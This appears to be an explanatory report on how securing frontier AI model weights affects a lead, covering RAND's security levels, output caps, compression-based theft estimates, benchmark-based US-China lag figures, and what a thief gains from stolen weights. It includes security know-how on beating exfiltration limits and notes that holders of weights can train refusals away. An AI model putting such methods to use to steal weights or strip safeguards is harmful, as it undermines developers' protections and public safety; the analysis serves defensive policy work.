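# How much securing model weights lengthens a frontier AI lead

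## What is a frontier lead, and what does securing the weights protect?

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while other companies and countries, especially China, try to catch up. The developer in front is the leader, and a developer behind it is a follower. The gap between them is usually measured in time. If the leader's model first reaches some level of skill in January and the follower's reaches it in August, the leader has a seven-month lead and the follower has a seven-month lag. Public measurements put the current lead at months rather than years, but they cover only released models, because outsiders cannot test the others.

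During those months, only the leader has the capability. The leader can sell it, use it for scientific or military purposes, or spend some of the time on safety testing without losing first place.

A frontier AI model is a neural network, which turns text or images into numbers and passes them through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. They start out random, and training gradually adjusts them, using enormous amounts of data, until the network's output is useful. The developer then has a file containing the trained weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) put the size of these files for frontier models at terabytes, or thousands of gigabytes.

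Training a frontier model costs far more than using the weights it produces. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, puts the cost of compute, data and engineering at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs about as much as the disk that stores them. A thief also needs chips to run the model, so *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) treats possession of the weights as necessary but not sufficient for having the capability. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, recommends sixty-four or more AI accelerators for its Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone may download, but that is a tiny fraction of what it takes to train a frontier model.

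### How a developer keeps the file in

Weight security means the measures that stop this file from leaving the developer's control. The simplest is to keep few copies and limit who can access them. For a lab that wants to withstand criminals and its own disgruntled staff, RAND suggested that at most 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights under an output limit, 50 should have direct access on an isolated network, and 20 should be able to make copies. Everyone else works through an interface that takes text in and gives text out. The interface needs care, because a harmless-looking function that returns one weight at a time, by its position in the file, will return all of them if somebody runs it often enough. Some of RAND's interviewees thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary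 or unworkable.

A cap on the data leaving a data centre limits how much an attacker can steal. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the example of a data centre that only 10 gigabytes leave, so nobody can have stolen more than that, however clever the break-in. In one of RAND's examples, a server lets out 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. At that rate, a one-terabyte file would take about 285 years to get out.

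Compression would let a thief steal the weights sooner. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) reports shrinking weights more than sixteenfold with little loss of quality, by dropping the usual requirement that the compressed model also run efficiently. Sixteenfold compression would cut the 285 years to 18, which is still a comfortable margin. But RAND also suggested a quota of one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. An attacker who controlled all 50 could take the terabyte of weights, once compressed, in under six weeks.

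The total data leaving across all connections matters more than any one person's allowance. To defend against state hackers, RAND proposed that hardware enforce a limit on this total, for example through cables of limited bandwidth, at something like 5 percent of the file's size per year. If the model were compressed sixteenfold, a thief could copy out all of it within that cap in about fifteen months. But the cap only has to delay the thief until the model is no longer worth stealing, and fifteen months is long when leads are measured in months. RAND advised setting limits as if the file were at least ten times smaller than it is, and said that the right threshold needed more research.

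Output caps also limit a commercial model's answers, since those are outgoing data too. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about the caps. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that ordinary users would hardly notice, while others called them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* offers a partial solution. Text compresses far better than weights do, so a developer can compress the answers and set the cap lower.

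Encryption protects a file on a disk or a cable, but a chip needs the decrypted numbers to calculate with them. Confidential computing is designed to protect the weights during that calculation by decrypting them only inside a sealed area of the chip. This area generates its own key, runs only code that auditors have checked and signed, and outputs only the model's answer. RAND's interviewees overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing is important, but in mid-2024 the versions for AI chips did not yet protect against an attacker with physical access to the hardware.

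### RAND's five security levels

For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts from the labs, the security industry and government. It listed 38 ways to obtain model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins, and graded defences into levels by the kind of attacker each should stop. Each level includes all the defences in the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
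|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Encrypted weights, kept on servers only; outside penetration tests |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Copy-resistant interfaces, two-person approval of sensitive code, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware caps on output, confidential computing, four independent layers of defence |
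| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated storage, eight independent layers of defence |

SL4 is meant to stop a state's standard cyber operations, and SL5 its top-priority ones. The top cyber powers can mount a standard operation more than a hundred times a year, but a top-priority one only a handful of times. A government that thought a rival's AI lead dangerous would presumably use one of its top-priority operations to steal the weights. RAND is accordingly more cautious about SL5, saying that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" do so.

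In 2024 RAND named eight urgent security measures for AI labs, including moving all copies of the weights to a few monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access, and hardening the interfaces. No frontier developer had fully implemented them, though most were feasible within about a year. Defending an internet-connected model against the most capable states was not yet feasible, and developing what was missing might take about five years. The experts also disagreed about what the upper security levels require. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anybody. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's priority operation, and if they are right, a lead cannot be fully secured against such a state.

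### Where the labs stand in 2026

Frontier AI companies' security is roughly in the middle of the SL scale. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had put in place more than 100 security controls, including two-party approval for access to weights and a preliminary cap on outgoing data, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. That corresponds to SL3. Outside estimates are similar. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 assessment, puts the frontier companies broadly at SL3, and the speaker in an undated talk, *Security*, guessed that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4.

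The newest evidence is a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays its central claim, that two people familiar with the matter place both companies at or just below SL3, with security good enough against criminals but unreliable against government hackers. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) has the same wording. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below SL3, probably a loose reading of the same sentence. Two unnamed people are weak evidence, but Anthropic's own description of its targets suggests the same.

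Both companies are trying to reach a higher security level. Constantin (2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*) reported in November that they were recruiting from the intelligence services. SL5 remains mostly a plan. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from May 2026, is a first revision of the requirements for an SL5 data centre.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed public case of frontier weights being stolen as of December 2025, though leaks have occurred. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which a leading model's weights leaked permanently, and cited press reports about Meta's in 2023 and Mistral's in 2024. The lack of confirmed thefts is weaker evidence than it looks that none has occurred, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks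 they knew of had never become public.

### Why a cap stops a file and not an idea

Most publicly known intrusions at the leading labs gave the intruders something other than model weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a 2023 case in which a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly gained use of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Neither is reported to have obtained a weights file.

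Knowledge is much harder to protect than weights. The server that would need 285 years to release a terabyte would release a page of plain text, about three kilobytes, in under half a minute. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND sequel on the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, notes that some of the most valuable insights are so compact that they could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Such insights have no natural "size defense". They are also kept in more places than weights, because engineers need them in order to work. A developer can restrict access to code, documents and slides, much as it can forbid anyone to keep weights on a laptop, but it cannot stop researchers from remembering what they did last year.

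A rival that steals the weights file has a working model at once. If it steals an algorithmic insight instead, it still has to train a model, but it can use the insight in every model it trains from then on, provided it has the chips, data and engineers. The two kinds of theft overlap a little, because the structure of a stolen weights file can reveal some of the techniques used to build the model.

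### Five ways to catch up, and one test

A follower can close the gap by any of these routes, and will normally use several at once:

- It steals the weights and runs the leader's own model.
- It distils the leader's model, which means putting great numbers of questions to it and training a model of its own on the answers; American security agencies accused six China-based firms of doing this on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).
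- It picks up the leader's research ideas, from published papers or from leaks.
- It hires people who used to work for the leader.
- It does its own research on its own compute.

Weight security acts on theft alone. (RAND's benchmarks also include some defences against distillation, such as limits on queries per account, but those guard the model's answers rather than the file.) The way to find out what it is worth is therefore to compare two lags, one with the weights secure and one without, and to leave everything else as it is:

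$$\text{months added} = L_{\text{secure}} - L_{\text{open}}$$

Here $L_{\text{secure}}$ is the own-route lag, meaning how far behind the follower would be if it never obtained the leader's weights, and $L_{\text{open}}$ is its lag when theft is possible. In an invented example, a follower would be seven months behind without the weights and two months behind with them, so security adds five months. If better distillation cut the seven months to three, the same security would add only one month. If theft had an even chance of success, the expected gain in the first case would be two and a half months. Any delay that strict security causes in the leader's own research reduces the gain by the same amount.

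*AI Security Priorities* warns that a successful thief could wipe out potentially years of technological advantage. By the same test, that can be true only if the thief would have needed years to catch up without the theft, or if it goes on to overtake the leader.

A measured lag could be either the own-route lag or the shorter lag that follows a theft. If nobody has stolen frontier weights so far, public tests measure the own-route lag, and securing the weights preserves whatever part of it a theft would remove. If a state has secretly taken a model and the state's developers have learned from it, the measured lag is already the shorter one, and the own-route lag is longer than the tests suggest. If the state only ran the stolen model in secret, the theft would not affect public scores.

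## How far behind are the followers, and how is that measured?

Securing model weights can lengthen a lead by no more than the time the follower would need to catch up without stealing them. Published estimates of how far China's developers are behind range from under two months to fourteen months. Much of that spread arises because the estimators measured different things on different dates.

To estimate the gap in months, an evaluator gives the leader's and the follower's models the same tests, places both on one capability scale, and finds the date when the leader first reached the follower's current level.

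### One score from many tests

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A simple average would mislead, because some benchmarks are much harder than others and few models have taken them all. The index relies instead on item response theory, a statistical method that grades exam-takers and exam questions at the same time. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. In symbols:

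$$\text{expected score} = \sigma\big(\alpha(\theta - \delta)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$\theta$ is the model's capability, $\delta$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope $\alpha$ is how sharply scores rise with capability. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. A computer searches for the values of $\theta$, $\delta$ and $\alpha$ that best fit all recorded scores. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

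Every model at the top of this index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with a range of four to fourteen, according to an Epoch AI analysis of models up to December 2025. For open-weight models since January 2026, Epoch AI reports an average lag of four months and an average gap of eight points.

To convert points into months, one needs the speed of the frontier. It has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Eight points are therefore worth

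$$\frac{8}{14} \times 12 \approx 7 \text{ months.}$$

The frontier for models without reasoning rose by only 6 points a year, and at that speed the same 8 points would equal a lag of sixteen months. If the frontier sped up to 28 points a year, they would equal about three and a half months. When progress accelerates, a fixed gap in points therefore represents less time, while a follower that stays seven months behind falls further behind in points, from 8 at today's trend to 16 at twice the speed.

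The converted figure is seven months, but Epoch AI counted four for the same gap. Four looks low, because Epoch compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Some of the mismatch probably arises because models come out at intervals and their scores never match exactly, so the count depends on which earlier model one treats as the follower's equal.

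Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, scores 157.3. The frontier stood just below that on 5 February, with GPT-5.3 Codex at 156.2, and just above it on 5 March, with GPT-5.4 Pro at 158.6. K3 was therefore between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind on the day it came out. scaling01 got the same range from an earlier estimate of K3's score. Applying this method to Epoch AI's scores for four models that were China's best when they appeared gives a fairly steady picture:

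| Model | Released in 2026 | ECI | Months behind on release day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January | 148.2 | 5.7 to 7.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.0 | 5.0 to 6.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May | 153.6 | 5.2 to 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157.3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |

The lag shortened by a month or two in half a year, if at all. The 90 percent interval around K3's score is five points wide, equal to about four months of progress at the current trend, so a one-month difference between two rows means little.

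### DeepSeek V4 on two sets of tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, evaluates Chinese models for the American government. In its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, CAISI (2026) put the lag at about eight months. Its formula is simpler than the ECI's and works on single tasks instead of whole benchmarks:

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j)$$

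CAISI assumed that the chance $p_{ij}$ that model $i$ solves task $j$ depends only on the model's capability minus the task's difficulty. It estimated both from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to five domains: cyber (hacking), software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It reported capability on a scale like chess ratings, where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The 460-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 multiplies the odds by about fourteen, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93 percent of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time. The model closest to V4 Pro in capability was GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

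The benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report gave a much smaller gap. CAISI noted that on those, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes DeepSeek's technical paper as saying that the model trails the frontier "by approximately 3 to 6 months". DeepSeek's own estimate is therefore closer to CAISI's eight months than the two-month gap on its benchmarks suggests.

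Some of CAISI's results, in percent of tasks solved, show where the difference comes from:

| Benchmark | Are the tasks public? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics) | Yes | 99 | 94 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 71 | 46 | 32 |
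| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | No | 79 | 63 | 46 |

PortBench and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2 are held-out benchmarks, so their questions are not public and developers cannot train on them. V4 Pro was 16 or 17 points behind Opus 4.6 on both, although it matched or beat Opus 4.6 on public science and mathematics questions. One would expect this pattern if V4 Pro's training had included material close to the public tests.

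Exposure to the questions cannot explain everything, though, because V4 Pro was also 14 points behind on the hacking puzzles, which are public. The kind of work also matters. Chinese models do best on exam questions, where all the leading models score near full marks, and worst on long, multi-step tasks. CAISI had already found this in November 2025 with Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which beat GPT-5 on the SMT mathematics problems by 93 percent to 92 but solved 40 percent of a set of hacking challenges, compared with 73.5 percent for GPT-5.

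The same disagreement recurred with the next models. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, said its GLM-5.2 of June 2026 fell between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, which would put it one or two months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it level overall with GPT-5.2, a model six months older, and found it well below Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Moonshot reported that K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks. scaling01 points out that 24 of those 35 tested vision or agent work (tasks where the model acts on its own with tools), and that none tested hacking or serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. Clark, a co-founder of Moonshot's competitor Anthropic, suspected in *Import AI 465* that Moonshot had tuned K3 to the popular benchmarks in a way that somewhat reduced its general ability.

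### Objections to the eight-month figure

CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to be ahead. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared in the announcement that "American AI dominates". An evaluator with a stake in the answer could pick tests on which the rival does badly. CAISI says it committed to its benchmark suite beforehand and did not select benchmarks based on results.

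That rules out picking benchmarks after the fact, but CAISI still designed the suite, and outsiders cannot rerun PortBench, a private benchmark that CAISI built. Epoch AI's result is more reassuring because Epoch is outside the government. It gives V4 Pro an ECI of 149.2, just below GPT-5's 150. Two evaluators using different methods therefore matched V4 Pro to GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier.

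The test conditions are also open to question. CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own servers, in its own simple agent program, and capped how much text the model could process per task. A developer would tune all of this to its model, and small choices matter. CAISI found that leaving out Z.ai's recommended prompt lowered GLM-5.2's mathematics scores by 5 to 10 percent. CAISI used the developers' recommended settings, gave all models the same budgets, and checked that it could reproduce the developers' own scores on GPQA-Diamond. That check would catch a broken installation, but it would not show whether a better agent program could improve a Chinese model's results on long tasks, where the measured gap is widest.

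A third problem is that the formula gives each model one number and assumes that a more capable model has the advantage on every task. CAISI chose it because it is simple and predicts well. But V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 in mathematics and lost to it by 16 points on PortBench, and a single number cannot represent both results. The eight-month estimate averages a short lag on exam questions and a longer one on practical work, and it would change if CAISI weighted the domains differently. A rival state would care more about some of these domains than others.

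### Hacking skill

Governments probably watch the lag in hacking ability most closely, and Britain's AI Security Institute measures it separately. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that recent open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute's internal tests had shown a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

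The four-month end of that range comes from 70 short tasks, which run from puzzles for people with some technical background to problems for specialists with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older, and V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The seven-month end comes from simulated company networks that a model must break into by itself. One of them, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was new. UK AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks and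 cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses its way in a long task. It also says its set-up probably understates the open models' ability slightly, since it did not try to get their best performance.

K3 came out too late for that comparison, and the two governments' institutes tested it together. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it above GLM-5.2 and well below the American leaders:

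| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Much higher |
| Full hijacks of the target in ExploitBench, out of 41 | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete runs of The Last Ones, out of 10 | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 |

ExploitBench gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and asks it to build the most powerful attack it can. K3 never achieved the worst outcome for a victim, in which the attacker can run any code on the machine. The institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months. K3's overall hacking score is based on this benchmark alone, so its margin of error is wider than the other models'.

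A lag in hacking also depends on how reliable the follower has to be. K3 has caught up with the earlier models that completed The Last Ones if being able to complete it is enough, but not if it has to succeed more often than not. A follower can also be dangerous while it is still behind. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3, a newer open-weight model, built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each by working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. The same approach failed against Chrome.

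### Gaps in percent

Newspapers often report the gap as a percentage, which suggests that China has almost caught up. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, the news company's research arm, put Chinese models 9 percent behind in May 2026 and 6 percent behind in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reports that the figure fell to about 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. It also cites Stanford's AI Index, which had put the gap at 2.7 percent in March, while Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for earlier in the year was 15 percent. These percentages differ from one another more than the estimates in months do.

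No formula converts these percentages into months, because a percentage depends on how the scale was built. On a test with a maximum score, the best models score close together. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on one of CAISI's mathematics tests, although they were about eight months apart overall. On a scale without a maximum, such as the ECI, the percentage depends on where the zero is set. In July K3 was 3 percent below Claude Fable 5, then the top model, which was a lag of about five months. If Epoch had set GPT-5 at 50 points instead of 150, the same gap would be 8 percent.

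Even when the lag is expressed in months, it depends on the index used. scaling01 also measured K3 against the Artificial Analysis index, a popular ranking in which agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the weight, and found a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months. scaling01 regards that index as a measure of everyday usefulness, because people set its weights by hand and it doesn't account for how hard each test is. It may be the better guide for a company choosing a model, but the ECI and the held-out tests are more relevant to a government worried about what only the strongest models can do.

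### Behind what, and since when?

The lag also depends on which developers are compared. American labs overtake one another quickly. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after March 2023, but the second-longest lead by a single model, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted little more than three months. The longer lags described above are those of Chinese or open-weight models behind the leading American model at the time.

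All of these lags are also counted from public releases, and a leader has its model before the public does. So does the follower. The lag between the finished models is

$$L_{\text{finished}} = L_{\text{public}} + h_{\text{leader}} - h_{\text{follower}}$$

where $h$ is how long each developer holds a finished model before release. If the leader waits three months and the follower one, a public lag of five months hides a real one of seven. Anthropic's staff, for example, had access to a version of the Mythos Preview model six weeks before its announcement. scaling01 guesses that the more thorough safety testing of American labs could add about a month to the lag.

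The lag also changes from day to day. It is shortest on the day a follower releases a model, then grows by a month every month until that follower's next release or until another follower does better. K3 was about five months behind in July and eight to nine months behind on 9 November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Bogaart and colleagues reported that Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI, against a previous record of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. K3's 157 is the highest Chinese score in Epoch's data up to the start of September, so the true Chinese lag in November was shorter if a later model, such as V4.1 Flash or GLM 5.3, did better.

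Fable 5.2 also shows that converting points to months can be badly wrong when the frontier speeds up. It was 17 points ahead of K3, which is almost fifteen months at 14 points a year, yet the frontier had needed only eight or nine months to advance that far. This is because the record had risen from 162.5 in June to 174 in November, a pace of about 28 points a year. The earlier trend would have predicted about 168 for November, and 174 is at the very top of Epoch AI's 90 percent range. Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable's score is one data point. If the faster pace lasts, a five-month lag will mean twice as large a capability gap as it did in the spring.

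The time a follower still needs to reach today's frontier is the more useful measure of how long a lead will last. scaling01 calls this the forward-looking gap. The usual measure, which scaling01 calls the backward-looking gap, is how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. The two are equal only if the follower takes as long over each stretch of progress as the leader did. K3's backward-looking gap was about five months. scaling01 forecast that Chinese models would reach 161, the estimated score of Mythos Preview, in March 2027, eleven months after that model's announcement, with a range of roughly nine to fourteen months.

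The same calculation for Fable 5.2 is uncertain because it depends on how fast the best Chinese score rises. If it rises from K3's 157 by 14 points a year, it will reach 174 around the start of October 2027, almost eleven months after Fable's release. If it rises by 28 points a year, as the American record has lately, it will reach 174 in February 2027, three and a half months after the release.

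Recent news from China makes the faster pace less likely. An American rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot expects its major releases to come twelve or more months apart, instead of the usual six, if it loses all overseas computing power. Z.ai missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters (weights), partly because of American safeguards against distillation, and the release could slip into 2027. On 23 November it instead released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size.

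## What would a rival gain from stolen weights, and how long would the gain last?

A Chinese developer with a copy of Claude Fable 5.2 would have a model that scores 174 without waiting until 2027. Its lag would be close to zero once the copy was running on its own chips. But it would still lack most of Anthropic's knowledge of how to build the next model, and the copy would start to become outdated immediately.

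### The day after

Much of what restrains a commercial model is separate from its weights. Developers run programs that screen conversations, and they suspend accounts that break the rules, but neither restraint comes with the weights. Training also teaches the model to refuse some requests, but anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. Chris McGuire, who studies US-China competition, calls this relatively easy in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). Many people already do it to open-weight models. In July, more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, had tags indicating that someone had removed the safeguards, according to Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026).

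A stolen copy might outperform the version that customers pay for, because a thief could run it without the safeguards that interrupt some tasks. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* reports how K3 compared with its American rivals in Moonshot's tests. Claude Fable 5 "hit fallbacks" on 35 percent of the tasks in one software benchmark and on 13 of 80 tasks in another. A fallback seems to mean that a safeguard passed the task to a weaker model, and Moonshot conceded that this may have lowered Fable's score. GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguard against hacking interrupted 10 of the same 80 tasks. Public scores that include such interruptions understate what the weights can do without safeguards.

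A rival could also train its own model on the stolen model's outputs, a method called distillation, and the developer could not cut off its access. A company that distils a model through a commercial service pays for each answer, sees only the text the developer chooses to show, and may lose its accounts. With the weights, it could ask as many questions as its chips allow, read the model's full working, and record the probability the model gives to every possible next token. Those probabilities teach a student model more than the chosen token alone.

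Finally, the thief might get a model that no customer has seen. Anthropic disclosed in August that it was using an unreleased "Model 2" heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company saw a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks and had no plans to release the model. Stealing such a model would eliminate both the rival's lag behind the leader's public models and the extra months the leader gains by keeping its best work private.

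### What the file leaves out

Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that the weights show how a model is built but little about how its developer trained it. Kimi K3 is a good test because anyone can legally download its weights and read Moonshot's technical report. Yet NVIDIA lists as undisclosed the size of K3's training data and how Moonshot collected and labelled it. Someone who downloads K3 can run and adapt it but could not repeat the training that produced it.

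Banerjee allows one exception. If a lab had trained the model on its internal documents, a thief might get the lab's secrets just by asking the model about them. A commenter on the post doubted that current models contain such secrets. Banerjee also suspects that anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the algorithmic secrets too, which would make the loss much worse.

### The chips to run it

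K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot stores most of them in four bits, or half a byte, each:

$$2.8 \times 10^{12} \times 0.5 \text{ bytes} = 1.4 \text{ terabytes}$$

The real file is 1.56 terabytes because some parts of the model need greater precision, as SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* explains. All of it has to fit in the AI chips' fast memory. K3 consists largely of 896 sub-networks called experts and uses only 16 of them for each token, so fewer than 4 percent of its weights are used in any one step. Yotta Labs' *Kimi K3 Hardware Requirements* (2026) notes that this reduces calculation but not memory, since nobody knows in advance which 16 the next token will need. Yotta Labs, which rents out chips, suggests about 2 terabytes of memory to leave room for conversations in progress.

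| Chips | Total memory | Does K3 fit? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 Nvidia H200 | 1.1 TB | No |
| 8 Nvidia B200 | 1.5 TB | Just short |
| 16 Nvidia H200 | 2.3 TB | Yes |
| 8 Nvidia GB300 | 2.3 TB | Yes |
| 64 Nvidia B200 | 12.3 TB | Yes, about six copies |

vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a guide to running the model with popular free software, gives eight GB300 chips, with 288 gigabytes of memory each, as the minimum. Yotta Labs thinks that no eight-chip server can realistically run K3, but it considered only chips with at most 192 gigabytes. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for serving many users at once. 凤凰网's *没两辆劳斯莱斯幻影，别想部署开源大模型* (2026), a Chinese news article, prices 64 B200s at 25.6 million yuan, or about $3.6 million. That is on the order of one percent of the cost of training a frontier model.

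A spy agency could therefore run a stolen model of this size on one or a few racks. Running it for a whole country's programmers would take far more computing power. At the $15 Moonshot charges for a million tokens of output, an agent that writes 50 tokens a second without stopping costs about $65 a day. A hundred such agents would cost $2.4 million a year and ten thousand would cost about $240 million, not counting the text they read. Even Moonshot, which owns K3, ran short of computing power. Yicai, the Chinese business outlet that later published 吕 (2026), *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计*, reported on 19 July, three days after K3's release, that Moonshot was pausing new consumer subscriptions because of the shortage.

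McGuire says that American firms make almost all the chips that can run K3. China has some alternative, though. *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万* (张, 2026) reports that Huawei announced on the day the weights came out that its Ascend chips supported K3. Moonshot also wrote software to help others run its model, but a thief would get no such help and would have to adapt the stolen model to whatever chips it had.

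### How the gain fades

Stolen weights are a snapshot. A month after the theft the copy is a month old, and if the leader has released something better by then, the thief is behind again. Meanwhile the thief's own developers keep improving their models, and at some point one of those overtakes the copy. Suppose the stolen model scores $S$, the follower's best model scores $F$ on the day of the theft, and the follower improves by $r$ points a month. The thief's advantage over having stolen nothing, $t$ months later, is then

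$$A(t) = (S - F) - rt, \qquad \text{which reaches zero at } T = \frac{S - F}{r}.$$

$T$ is the forward-looking gap, which was between three and a half and eleven months for Fable 5.2 on its release day. The thief's advantage shrinks throughout this period. If it shrinks at a constant rate, the thief gets three quarters of the benefit in the first half.

An advantage in hacking ability may fade faster than that. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. By 30 September, it was warning that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had hacking abilities in the same class, according to *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026). Anthropic is a competitor and was complaining about GLM's weak safeguards, so it had some reason to make GLM look dangerous. But if Anthropic is right, a state that stole Mythos Preview in April had less than six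 months before anyone could download a model with comparable hacking abilities.

The thief can train the copy further so that it goes out of date more slowly, or it can steal again. A thief that took the newest model every four months would never be more than about four months behind, and would average two. Banerjee thinks a lab that discovered a theft would tighten its security so much that the thief might get only one chance, but wouldn't be surprised if the thief got many.

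### What a thief can keep

The thief's own models catch up with the stolen copy on the same date whatever the thief uses the copy for, but some effects of using it before then last much longer.

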